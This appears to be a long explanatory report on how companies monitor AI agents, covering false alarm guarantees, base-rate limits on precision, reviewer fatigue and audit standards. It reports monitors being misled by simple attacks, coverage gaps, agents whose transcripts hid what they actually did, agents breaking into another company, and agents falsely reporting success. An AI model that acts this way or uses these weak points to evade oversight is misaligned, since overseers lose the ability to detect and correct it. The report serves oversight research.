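| Answers to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong final answer | A model trained to grade each step of a solution |
| FineHarm, a set of single exchanges | Harmful text | A small model trained on this dataset to judge each token |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful replies | A successful attack | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |

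The false alarm rate stayed within the limit for every monitor on every dataset, except that the version of e-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's mathematics answers. This is probably because the monitor has to estimate the ratios, so the bets are not exactly fair. Sadhuka and colleagues give the same explanation for similar failures in their own tests.

The detection rate depended mostly on the score. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on the same kind of material, it was close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard had no such training, it stayed below 80%. The two simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, while the calibrated version of e-valuator caught the most on the red-teaming conversations, so neither approach was better throughout. (The simple thresholds also tended to raise their alarms earlier.)

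In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the grading model's score with Mistral's confidence in the tokens it wrote, which takes almost no extra compute to obtain. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong answers using the grading model but only about half using Mistral's confidence. A company could make the same promise about false alarms with either score.

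They also set the simple thresholds to limit missed detections on the mathematics problems. The limit held, but a strict limit led to a high false alarm rate, especially for Claude. They write that e-valuator can't limit missed detections, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that it can if the user swaps the two hypotheses.

These results are good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, since the calibration and test data came from the same source. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the tests used written answers and conversations rather than agents acting on a computer. Failures were also common in the mathematics tests, where Claude got 10% of the problems wrong and Mistral 74%, so labelled examples were easy to collect. Few companies will have so many examples of an agent stealing data.

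### Betting on a coding agent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, applied the betting approach to a coding agent. A search over 5,356 simple conditions produced seven readable rules about events such as failed tool calls, repeated actions and edits. At each step, their monitor checks whether any rule applies and adjusts the gambler's money accordingly.

With these settings, a step on which a rule applies multiplies the money by about 1.07, and a step on which none applies multiplies it by about 0.77. The monitor stops the run when the money reaches 100 times the starting amount, which corresponds to α = 1%. Reaching that amount would take 73 steps even if a rule applied at every step.

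They tested the monitor on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The agent attempted 300 software problems. They used 180 to learn the rules and the other 120 to test them. Without a monitor, the agent solved 22 of the 120 test problems.

| Test runs | Stopped | Allowed to finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 29 | 69 | 98 |
| Would succeed | 3 | 19 | 22 |
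| Total | 32 | 88 | 120 |

Stopping runs early saved 34.46% of the tokens. Among the runs that finished, the share that succeeded rose from 18.33% (22 of 120) to 21.59% (19 of 88). Chen and colleagues call this share "output precision", which is different from the precision of the alarms. Of the 32 alarms, 29 (91%) were correct, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 82% of all the test runs would have failed anyway.

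The false alarm rate was 13.64%, or 3 of 22, even though α was 1%. This is consistent with the theory, because the 1% covers only false alarms caused by a run of bad luck in the betting. The method also lets the rules apply unusually often in up to 10% of the successful training runs. Its full guarantee adds allowances for having learned the rules from a limited sample, and these are probably large here, because the training set contained only 34 successful runs. A company that advertised "a 1% false alarm rate" because it had set α to 1% would be wrong. The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 35%.

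The monitor caught only 29 of the 98 failing runs, or about 30%. Chen and colleagues had designed the search to tolerate many misses by looking for rules that applied persistently in at least 40% of the failing runs in the training data. That makes sense for saving money, because each failing run the monitor stops is a gain and a missed one costs no more than before. It would make much less sense for a monitor meant to catch dangerous actions.

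### Predicting failure from a model of the agent

A company can also model the agent itself and estimate where a run is heading. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, as does Koohestani's AgentGuard. The company first describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then records example runs and counts how often the agent moves from one situation to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next situation 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or about 17%.

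ProbGuard uses these probabilities to compute the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation, such as leaving the stove on and unattended for too long. When this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of its tasks. Using ProbGuard to stop the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.42%. When ProbGuard issued a warning instead of stopping the agent, 14.07% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks.

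ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a set threshold, which is different from an error rate. In simulated driving, it raised false alarms on none of the safe runs at a threshold of 30%, on 75% of them at 50%, and on all of them at 70%, though 70% may sound like a moderate threshold. Wang and colleagues had to measure the false alarm rate at each threshold on labelled runs.

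ProbGuard has its own guarantee that, with enough example runs, the probability it computes will be within a stated distance of the true one, with a stated confidence. For an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 example runs. Driving would need 185 to 1,016, but only for a weaker form of the guarantee. They used 30 in each case to see whether the monitor was useful with little data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results.

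Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only errors in estimating the probabilities. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation, as the yes-or-no facts describe it. If the risk also depends on something those facts leave out, such as an instruction the robot received an hour ago, the prediction may be wrong no matter how many runs the company records.

### What a calibrated limit covers

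A company that has calibrated its monitor on 199 harmless runs can accurately say that, on average over calibration sets, the monitor raises an alarm on at most 5% of harmless runs like those used for calibration. This limit applies only to the score, label and population of runs used in the calibration.

If the company replaces the model behind the monitor or changes the monitor's instructions, the scores will change and the old threshold will no longer guarantee the error rate. The company has to recalibrate, even if the new monitor is better.

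"Harmless" means whatever the company's reviewers marked as harmless, so the accuracy of their labels matters. In the mathematics tests, a model could compare each final answer with the correct one, but misconduct is harder to label. If reviewers mistakenly put some bad runs in the harmless set, the high scores of those runs will raise the threshold. The monitor will then miss more failures, even though its false alarm rate looks excellent.

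The population matters because the limit assumes that new runs come from the same source as the old ones, which may stop being true once the monitor is in use. Even while that is true, the limit applies to the average over all harmless runs. Suppose 10% of a company's runs are database jobs with a false alarm rate of 32%, and the rest have a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 5%, but the database team will see alarms on almost a third of its harmless runs. Gao notes that a company can set a separate limit for each group, but it then needs enough labelled runs from each.

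A limit on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero. A monitor that ignores the agent and raises an alarm on a random 5% of runs also meets a 5% limit, but catches only 5% of failures.

Real monitors can do as badly. Gao tested one that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the result of a tool call. It ranked attempts well, scoring an attempt in which the agent obeyed above one in which it didn't about 92% of the time. Gao then set the threshold so that at most 5% of cases would produce a false alarm, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had wanted at least 40 such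 cases before drawing a firm conclusion, but if the cases are independent, catching none of 38 still implies, with 95% confidence, that the true detection rate is below about 8%.

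## The case that rare failures defeat strong promises

A company can keep its monitor's false alarm rate within a proven limit and still find that nearly every alarm is false. Sceptics argue that this will happen wherever failures are rare. A promise to catch these failures then depends on people who must read many hundreds of false alarms for each real one and will probably stop reading carefully.

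### Ten failures in a million runs

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, which gives a monitor's precision from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. A share *b* × *d* of all runs contain the target behaviour and raise an alarm. A share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless and raise one anyway. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

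Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs a month, and 10 of those runs contain the target behaviour. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises an alarm on 9 of the 10 bad runs and on about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision is about 9 in 10,009, or 0.09%, so a reviewer must read about 1,100 alarms for each real case.

A better detection rate barely improves precision. Even if the monitor caught all ten bad runs, only 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught nine, it could raise only nine false alarms for half of its alarms to be correct. That is a false alarm rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 1,100 times lower than 1%.

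The table gives the precision of a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs.

| Base rate | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.001% (10 in a million) | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

If failures become 100 times rarer, the false alarm rate has to fall about 100-fold to keep precision the same. So a company that makes its agents safer also makes each alarm less likely to be a real failure, unless it reduces the false alarm rate by about as much.

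The monitor in the example still narrows the search from a million runs to about 10,000, and bad runs are about 90 times as common among those as in the full set. It also flags 90% of the bad runs. But an alarm on a bad run helps only if somebody picks it out from the false alarms and acts on it.

### The argument in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test. The paper's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

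Axelsson assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the system detected every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it detected 70% of them.

Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and asked what would happen if the network's one security officer accepted 100 false alarms a day. The false alarm rate could rise to 1 in 1,000, but only about 2% of alarms would be real, and at that point "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

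Axelsson acknowledged that these figures were assumptions. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. A few systems came close, but several others had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

Yang, Chen and colleagues later measured what Axelsson had assumed. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* studied 115 million alerts from the network monitor of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, which some people would count as correct alarms. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity was legitimate.

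*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also reports that security staff attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches harmless activity. A more accurate rule won't remove these alarms, because the monitor needs more information about the situation. Monitoring agents poses the same problem, since an agent that deletes a database may be doing exactly what its user asked.

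Tests of agent monitors often hide the problem because they contain so many failures. On a test set in which half the runs are bad, the monitor with a precision of 0.09% would have a precision of 99%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

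They then tested several detectors themselves. A simple statistical model ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 runs, and only about 15 would be correct, a precision of 7.6%. That figure also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. Precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only those hardest to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little unless the seller also describes the harmless runs in the test.

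Stronger monitors do better, but most of their alarms are still false when rogue runs are rare enough. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, one language model caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. *StepShield* calculates that about 60% of this model's alarms are correct when 8.1% of runs are rogue. If only 10 runs in a million were rogue, about one alarm in 5,900 would be correct.

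*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a similar base rate of 8% and tests whether language models can predict an unethical action before it happens. To pass, a model had to miss at most 25% of these actions and reach a precision of at least 70%, and none did. The 8% is the share of user queries that are malicious. Models probably misbehave less often than that, so the assumption favors the monitors.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

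The problem is worst for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm on anything that departs from it. They can catch attacks that nobody has described in advance, but all the anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than the requirement.

Suppose a company flags the most unusual 1% of its million agent runs. It will get 10,000 alarms whether or not its agents did anything wrong. If ten runs were bad and all ten are flagged, precision is 0.1%. Some bad runs may well be missed, because an agent can wrongly delete a shared branch with the same command it uses properly every day.

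Two agent runs of the same task also usually diverge almost at once, so good runs keep containing sequences of actions that no earlier run contained. An anomaly detector that treats each new sequence as suspicious will flag this ordinary variation.

New tools can also cause false alarms. To simulate agents switching to unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that their detectors had learned. With the thresholds unchanged, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the simple model and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. These detectors had learned from labelled attacks, so they were not pure anomaly detectors, but unfamiliarity alone set them off. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the network's false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, so a company can prepare a monitor for a kind of novelty it foresees.

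### What happens to the reviewers

Reviewing the 10,009 alarms in the opening example at five minutes each would take about 834 hours a month, full-time work for five people. They would find one real case for about every 93 hours of review.

If the company hired only two reviewers, each working 160 hours a month, they would clear 3,840 alarms a month and leave more than 6,000 unreviewed. After six months, about 37,000 alarms would be waiting, and a new alarm at the back of the queue would wait more than nine months.

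The supercomputing centre's nine-person security team would have had between 2 and 11 seconds per alert if they had read every one themselves, working eight hours a day with no days off. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically. Even with so many alerts, the network monitor could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced.

A monitor can have high precision and still raise more alarms than people can review. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Uber that processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Of the alarms that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 49% were false and 17% were correct but harmless, mostly set off by Uber's own security testers. That 34% is hundreds of times better than 0.09%. But agents and their users exposed passwords and access keys so often that staff soon could not review all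 the resulting alarms.

Reviewers also become less careful. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. In a more recent trial by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers handled permission requests with dangerous commands planted among them. They blocked about 17% of those commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic found no such decline in its automated check. The testers were handling permission requests rather than alarms, so professional reviewers who expect trouble may stay more careful.

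A company with too many alarms will usually raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 90% to 50%. The reviewers now get about 1,000 alarms a month, which two people can easily read. But the company catches five bad runs instead of nine, and 199 of every 200 alarms are still false.

Companies can also add exceptions to a rule, and these tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of security rules. In one case, upgrades to Microsoft's Defender software kept triggering a rule about deleted scheduled tasks, so a maintainer made the rule ignore all deletions by machine accounts. The fix was reasonable, but nobody had set a date to review it. Across the collection, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of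 exceptions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when no other rule covered the same kind of attack.

A company that did this to its agent monitor could go on quoting a detection rate that it measured before the exceptions.

### Checking the alarms again

The most common reply to the sceptics is that a slower, more careful monitor can re-examine the alarms. If it keeps 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, the 10,009 alarms shrink to about 8 correct and 100 false, a precision of 7.5%. Another check of the same quality would leave about 7 correct alarms and 1 false one, a precision of 88%. Each check also loses some real cases, so the detection rate falls from 90% to 81% and then to 73%.

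This works only if the careful monitor doesn't make the same errors as the monitor before it. Its 1% error rate has to hold for harmless runs that have already raised an alarm, which are the harmless runs that look most suspicious.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 false alarms come from authorised security tests, which a monitor can't distinguish from attacks without a record of the authorisation. The careful monitor will keep all 500, along with 1% of the other 9,500. That leaves 595 false alarms and a precision of 1.3%. Adding more checks of the same kind won't remove the 500, so the company would do better to give the monitor the schedule of security tests.

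In Anthropic's auto mode, a careful check reviews the actions that a fast filter flags. The check wrongly upheld only about 5% of the flags on harmless actions, but it also raised the share of real oversteps that auto mode missed from 6.6% to 17%. According to Anthropic, the check usually identified the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their own tests. Uber's system uses a quick check to decide which sessions get a thorough one. It caught 67% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. When Li and colleagues sent every task to the thorough check, it caught about 80% of attacks but raised two false alarms.

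*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent as a second check on alarms. The agent investigated 794 security alerts, keeping 97.1% of the real ones and rejecting 73.4% of the false ones, which the paper describes as at least as good as experienced analysts under time pressure. If the agent did equally well on the 10,009 alarms, about 2,660 false ones would remain beside the 9 real ones, and precision would rise only to 0.3%.

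The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a filter that removed more alarms, cutting analysts' workload by about 90%. A cut of that size would leave around 950 alarms, at most nine of them real.

Anthropic's trial provides direct evidence that errors overlap. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of all 1,053, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught 6, so using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

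False alarms cluster too. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests detectors that flag an agent's calls when it may be about to leak information. At a flag rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would contain a flag if the flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because some episodes had several flags. Later flags on the same run are therefore weaker evidence than they look. One remedy discussed in the paper is to stop an agent only when two different detectors flag the same call.

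The strongest evidence against the sceptics is a study by Roelofs and colleagues (2024), which combined many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives. So very high precision is possible in a real organisation. But a company whose agents have failed ten times can't check its monitor nearly as well as one with 592 known attacks to test against.

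Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between responding to every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. But an agent that can delete a database in one step may do so before more evidence arrives.

### Ranking, narrower targets and common failures

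A company can also keep a capable monitor from flooding its reviewers by ranking alarms by severity and having people read only the top of the list. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs. Even if every alert was false, the false alarm rate was at most about 100 in a million, or 0.01%, far below the 1% in the sceptics' example.

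When reviewers read only the highest-ranked alarms, though, they can miss real failures further down. Suppose they read the top 500 of the 10,009 alarms, and six of the nine real cases are among them. The company then finds six of the ten bad runs, so it can't claim to catch 90%, even though its monitor raised an alarm on nine. Ranking by severity ensures that people read the alarms about deleted databases, but those alarms may be no more likely to be correct than the others.

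Narrowing the target behaviour often works better. After the flood of alarms at Uber, Li and colleagues built a simple check that blocks text resembling a password or key before it reaches the agent. It found 206 real credentials and raised 6 false alarms across hundreds of thousands of sessions, a precision of 97.2%. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, that is at most about 30 false alarms per million sessions. The true number may be higher, because they counted each credential only once, but this is still close to the rate that the sceptics' example requires. The check works because credentials follow recognisable patterns, and Li and colleagues say such checks fail where a monitor has to understand what a tool does or what company policy allows. Precision also doesn't measure how many credentials the check missed.

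Low volume also helps. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a malicious-package detector that a software company used for 37 days. Its makers set it to catch about 90% of malicious packages and accepted a false alarm rate of 10%. Because the company used few packages, the detector raised only 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. An engineer could review these in a few minutes, so low precision did little harm.

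Some failures are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. In one customer-service test, this happened in 3% of failed runs in one subject area and in 45% to 48% in others. If a fifth of all runs contained a false success, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would be correct in 96% of its alarms. Ranking runs for people to review also works well here. For the same number of reviews, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language model judge.

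The sceptics are therefore right about broad monitors for rare misconduct, where the false alarm rate must be extremely low and errors shared between checks limit how much adding more can help. Their argument is much weaker against a monitor for common mistakes or for one precisely described failure. It also assumes a known base rate, which a company usually has to estimate from samples.

### Why "99% accurate" means so little

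The monitor in the opening example classifies 989,999 of the million runs correctly, so the company could truthfully call it 99% accurate. If the company switched the monitor off and treated every run as harmless, it would classify 999,990 runs correctly, an accuracy of 99.999%.

When failures are rare, accuracy is almost the same as the share of harmless runs that raise no alarm, so it hardly changes whether the monitor catches nine bad runs or none. The share of unflagged runs that are harmless has the same defect. It is above 99.999% for this monitor and would be 99.999% without any monitor. Axelsson also noticed that this figure stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate.

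The malicious-package detector was 97.12% accurate over its 37 days of use. None of the packages the company used was attacked in that time, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 100% accurate.

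## The case for limited statements that an outsider can check

Auditors and independent evaluators favour narrow statements because a broad one, such as "our monitor is 99% accurate", can be true and still give customers almost no information. They think a company should name the system, period and behaviour that a statement covers, and keep evidence that someone else can examine. For example, a company might state that "from January to June, our monitor examined 95% of our billing agents' runs". This claim is modest, but an outsider with the right logs could disprove it if it were false.

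METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has bounds like these. It covers agents used inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, although the public version lacks some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

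### How auditors describe uncertainty

Financial auditors must give opinions on records they can't check in full. ISA 200, the international standard on the aims of an audit, requires them to obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. The standard describes this assurance as high but not absolute, because accounts contain estimates, auditors have limited time, managers may withhold information, and people who commit fraud may hide it carefully.

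Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. Under ISA 200, it depends on how likely the accounts are to be wrong and how likely the auditor is to miss the error. Auditors often multiply the two probabilities. If there is a 20% chance of a material error and the audit would miss a quarter of such errors, the audit risk is 5%. The standard doesn't define a reasonable percentage, and it treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement.

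Another international standard, ISAE 3000, fits monitoring claims more closely because it covers subjects other than past financial accounts. It has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company has fairly stated its coverage figure. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

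An auditor's statement that nothing came to their attention is more useful the harder they looked. One auditor might interview the monitoring team and read its dashboard, while another might match every request on the company's servers with the monitor's logs. Both could truthfully make the same statement, so ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to summarise the work behind the conclusion.

At either level, the auditor also needs suitable criteria, which are benchmarks that different people could apply with similar results. The claim "Our agents are continuously monitored" provides none, so an auditor could not give an opinion on it until the company specified which agents it meant and how often the monitor examines them.

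### A control that works as described

Technology companies often give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over security and sometimes over related matters such as privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

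A company could switch on an agent monitor on Monday and include it in a Type 1 report dated Tuesday. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would look for evidence that the monitor ran throughout the period the report covers, usually by checking a sample of its records.

Even a Type 2 report may provide little evidence about detection. Suppose a company describes its control this way: "An automated monitor examines every agent run within 24 hours, and an analyst reviews every alarm within two working days." The auditor samples runs and alarms from the past year and finds that every sampled run was scored on time and every sampled alarm was reviewed on time, so the control operated as the company described it.

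But suppose that 200 runs that year contained the target behaviour and the monitor raised an alarm on 60 of them. It would have missed 70%, and the auditor's sample would not show this, because missed failures and harmless runs are both recorded as a low score with no alarm. The monitor that Gao tested caught none of 38 cases at its chosen threshold, and it could have passed the same check.

The auditor also has to judge whether the design is suitable, and a careful auditor might ask for detection tests. But the SOC 2 criteria set no minimum detection rate, and the company writes the description of its own system. If a customer wants the auditor's opinion on detection, the company has to include a detection rate in the claim the auditor checks.

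### GovAI's five recommendations

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), GovAI, an AI governance research centre, looked for this kind of evidence at AI companies. Offline monitoring means reviewing runs after the agent has acted. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge how well this monitoring worked at Anthropic or OpenAI from what they had published. It knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

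OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with planted attacks, invented records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these records but not how often the records reached a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged records. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports, since employees may catch only the obvious cases.

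Anthropic has disclosed part of this gap. Charnock and colleagues report that it has published catch rates above 80%, but has also said that it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises flagged activity and people review it. It sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many real cases the new version no longer catches.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
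2. report what share of planted attacks the pipeline sends to human reviewers;
3. report what share of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make the planted attacks resemble real ones.

The list includes realism because the other figures depend on it. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the attacks.

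In October 2026, after GovAI's criticism, OpenAI described three ways it evaluates its monitoring: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. These tests could produce the figures GovAI wants, provided OpenAI counts the attacks that reach a person as well as those the first layer flags.

### Multiplying the stages

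A failure has to pass through every stage of the pipeline before anyone acts on it, so small losses at each stage add up. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bad runs in a pipeline where each stage performs well.

| Stage | Share that passes | Bad runs left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the run | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 855 |
| Later filters keep it | 90% | About 770 |
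| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | About 693 |

The end-to-end rate is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%. This company could truthfully advertise 95% coverage and a 90% detection rate while almost a third of its bad runs never reached anyone with the authority to respond. If only 80% of the escalations came within an hour, about 55% of bad runs would be escalated in that time.

The multiplication is correct only if the company measures each rate on the bad runs that reached that stage. The 95% must therefore be the share of bad runs that the monitor examines, which may differ from the share of all runs it examines. In the earlier example of a company that monitored its coding agents but not its research agents, the monitor examined 80% of all runs but only 29% of the bad ones. With the table's rates for the later stages, that company would escalate about 21% of its bad runs.

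Testing each stage separately can also give the wrong overall rate. Suppose half of a company's bad runs are wrongful deletions and half are wrongful uploads. The monitor flags every deletion and no uploads, and a later filter keeps uploads but discards deletions as routine. When tested separately on all the bad runs, each stage passes on 50% of them, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But no bad run passes both stages, because the filter discards everything the monitor flags. If both stages instead pass on the same obvious cases, the true rate will be higher than the product.

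Anthropic's auto mode provides a real example of a conditional rate. Its fast filter caught 93.4% of real oversteps, and the filter followed by the second check caught 83%, so the second check upheld about 89% (83/93.4) of the real oversteps that reached it.

GovAI's escalation rate is already conditional because it counts only the planted attacks that reached a reviewer. A company can also avoid the problem by feeding planted attacks into the start of the live pipeline and counting how many come out at the end.

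### Testing claims from inside the company

An outsider needs access to the pipeline to check these figures. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of the model also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an AI company makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

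In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applied this approach to monitoring and proposed six claims for evaluators to test. The claims concern whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would properly disclose the incident. They don't address measures that limit damage, such as blocking an action. The table pairs the first three claims, which are about coverage, capability and trust, with evidence that could support them. For coverage and capability, it draws on the evidence that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

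| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its models | A list of those settings, the rules that exempt traffic, and test runs sent from each setting to see whether they reach a monitor |
| Capability: monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which agents run inside the company without its knowledge or permission | Planted attacks on the live system, a check of the company's own catch rates, and a count of the flagged runs that later filters discard |
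| Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves | Tests of whether a monitor reports misconduct by agents built on the same model, and comparisons with monitors built on other models |

In a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring missed agents outside Claude Code and subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Simple attempts to mislead the monitors worked reliably, even when METR had warned the monitors about them. Anthropic fixed the subagent gap within 24 hours.

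Apollo's coverage claim would have failed this test. An evaluator could refute a claim about every setting by finding one unmonitored setting, but would need a complete list of settings to confirm it. The capability claim, that the monitors "would detect" a rogue deployment, is also harder to confirm than to refute because it is unconditional. An auditor would want it to specify a detection rate, a type of attack and a period.

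Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes an even stronger claim, that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Evaluators can support this only as far as they can show that somebody would have noticed an attempt.

### Whether the record understates the risk

Any count of past incidents has the same weakness. METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. Anyone attempting this has to ask how many incidents the record leaves out.

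METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of technical resets and runs that ended early. Charnock and colleagues also report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and results differ from what happened. Even a perfect monitor could have missed misconduct in these runs if it had access only to the transcripts.

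A company can roughly estimate its true number of cases by dividing the number it confirmed by its end-to-end rate. If it confirmed nine cases in a quarter and its pipeline escalates 69% of bad runs, the true number was probably around 13. If the pipeline escalates only 30%, the estimate is 30. This assumes that the pipeline does as well on real failures as on the tests that produced the rate. The method doesn't work for a company that has found no cases, because zero divided by any rate is still zero. That company has to look for failures in runs that raised no alarm.

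### How much to publish

Companies may object that publishing more about their monitoring would help attackers or agents trying to avoid detection. This is a serious objection to some disclosures. For example, GovAI recommends a table of coverage by deployment type, which would show where monitoring is weakest, and an agent with web access might be able to read it.

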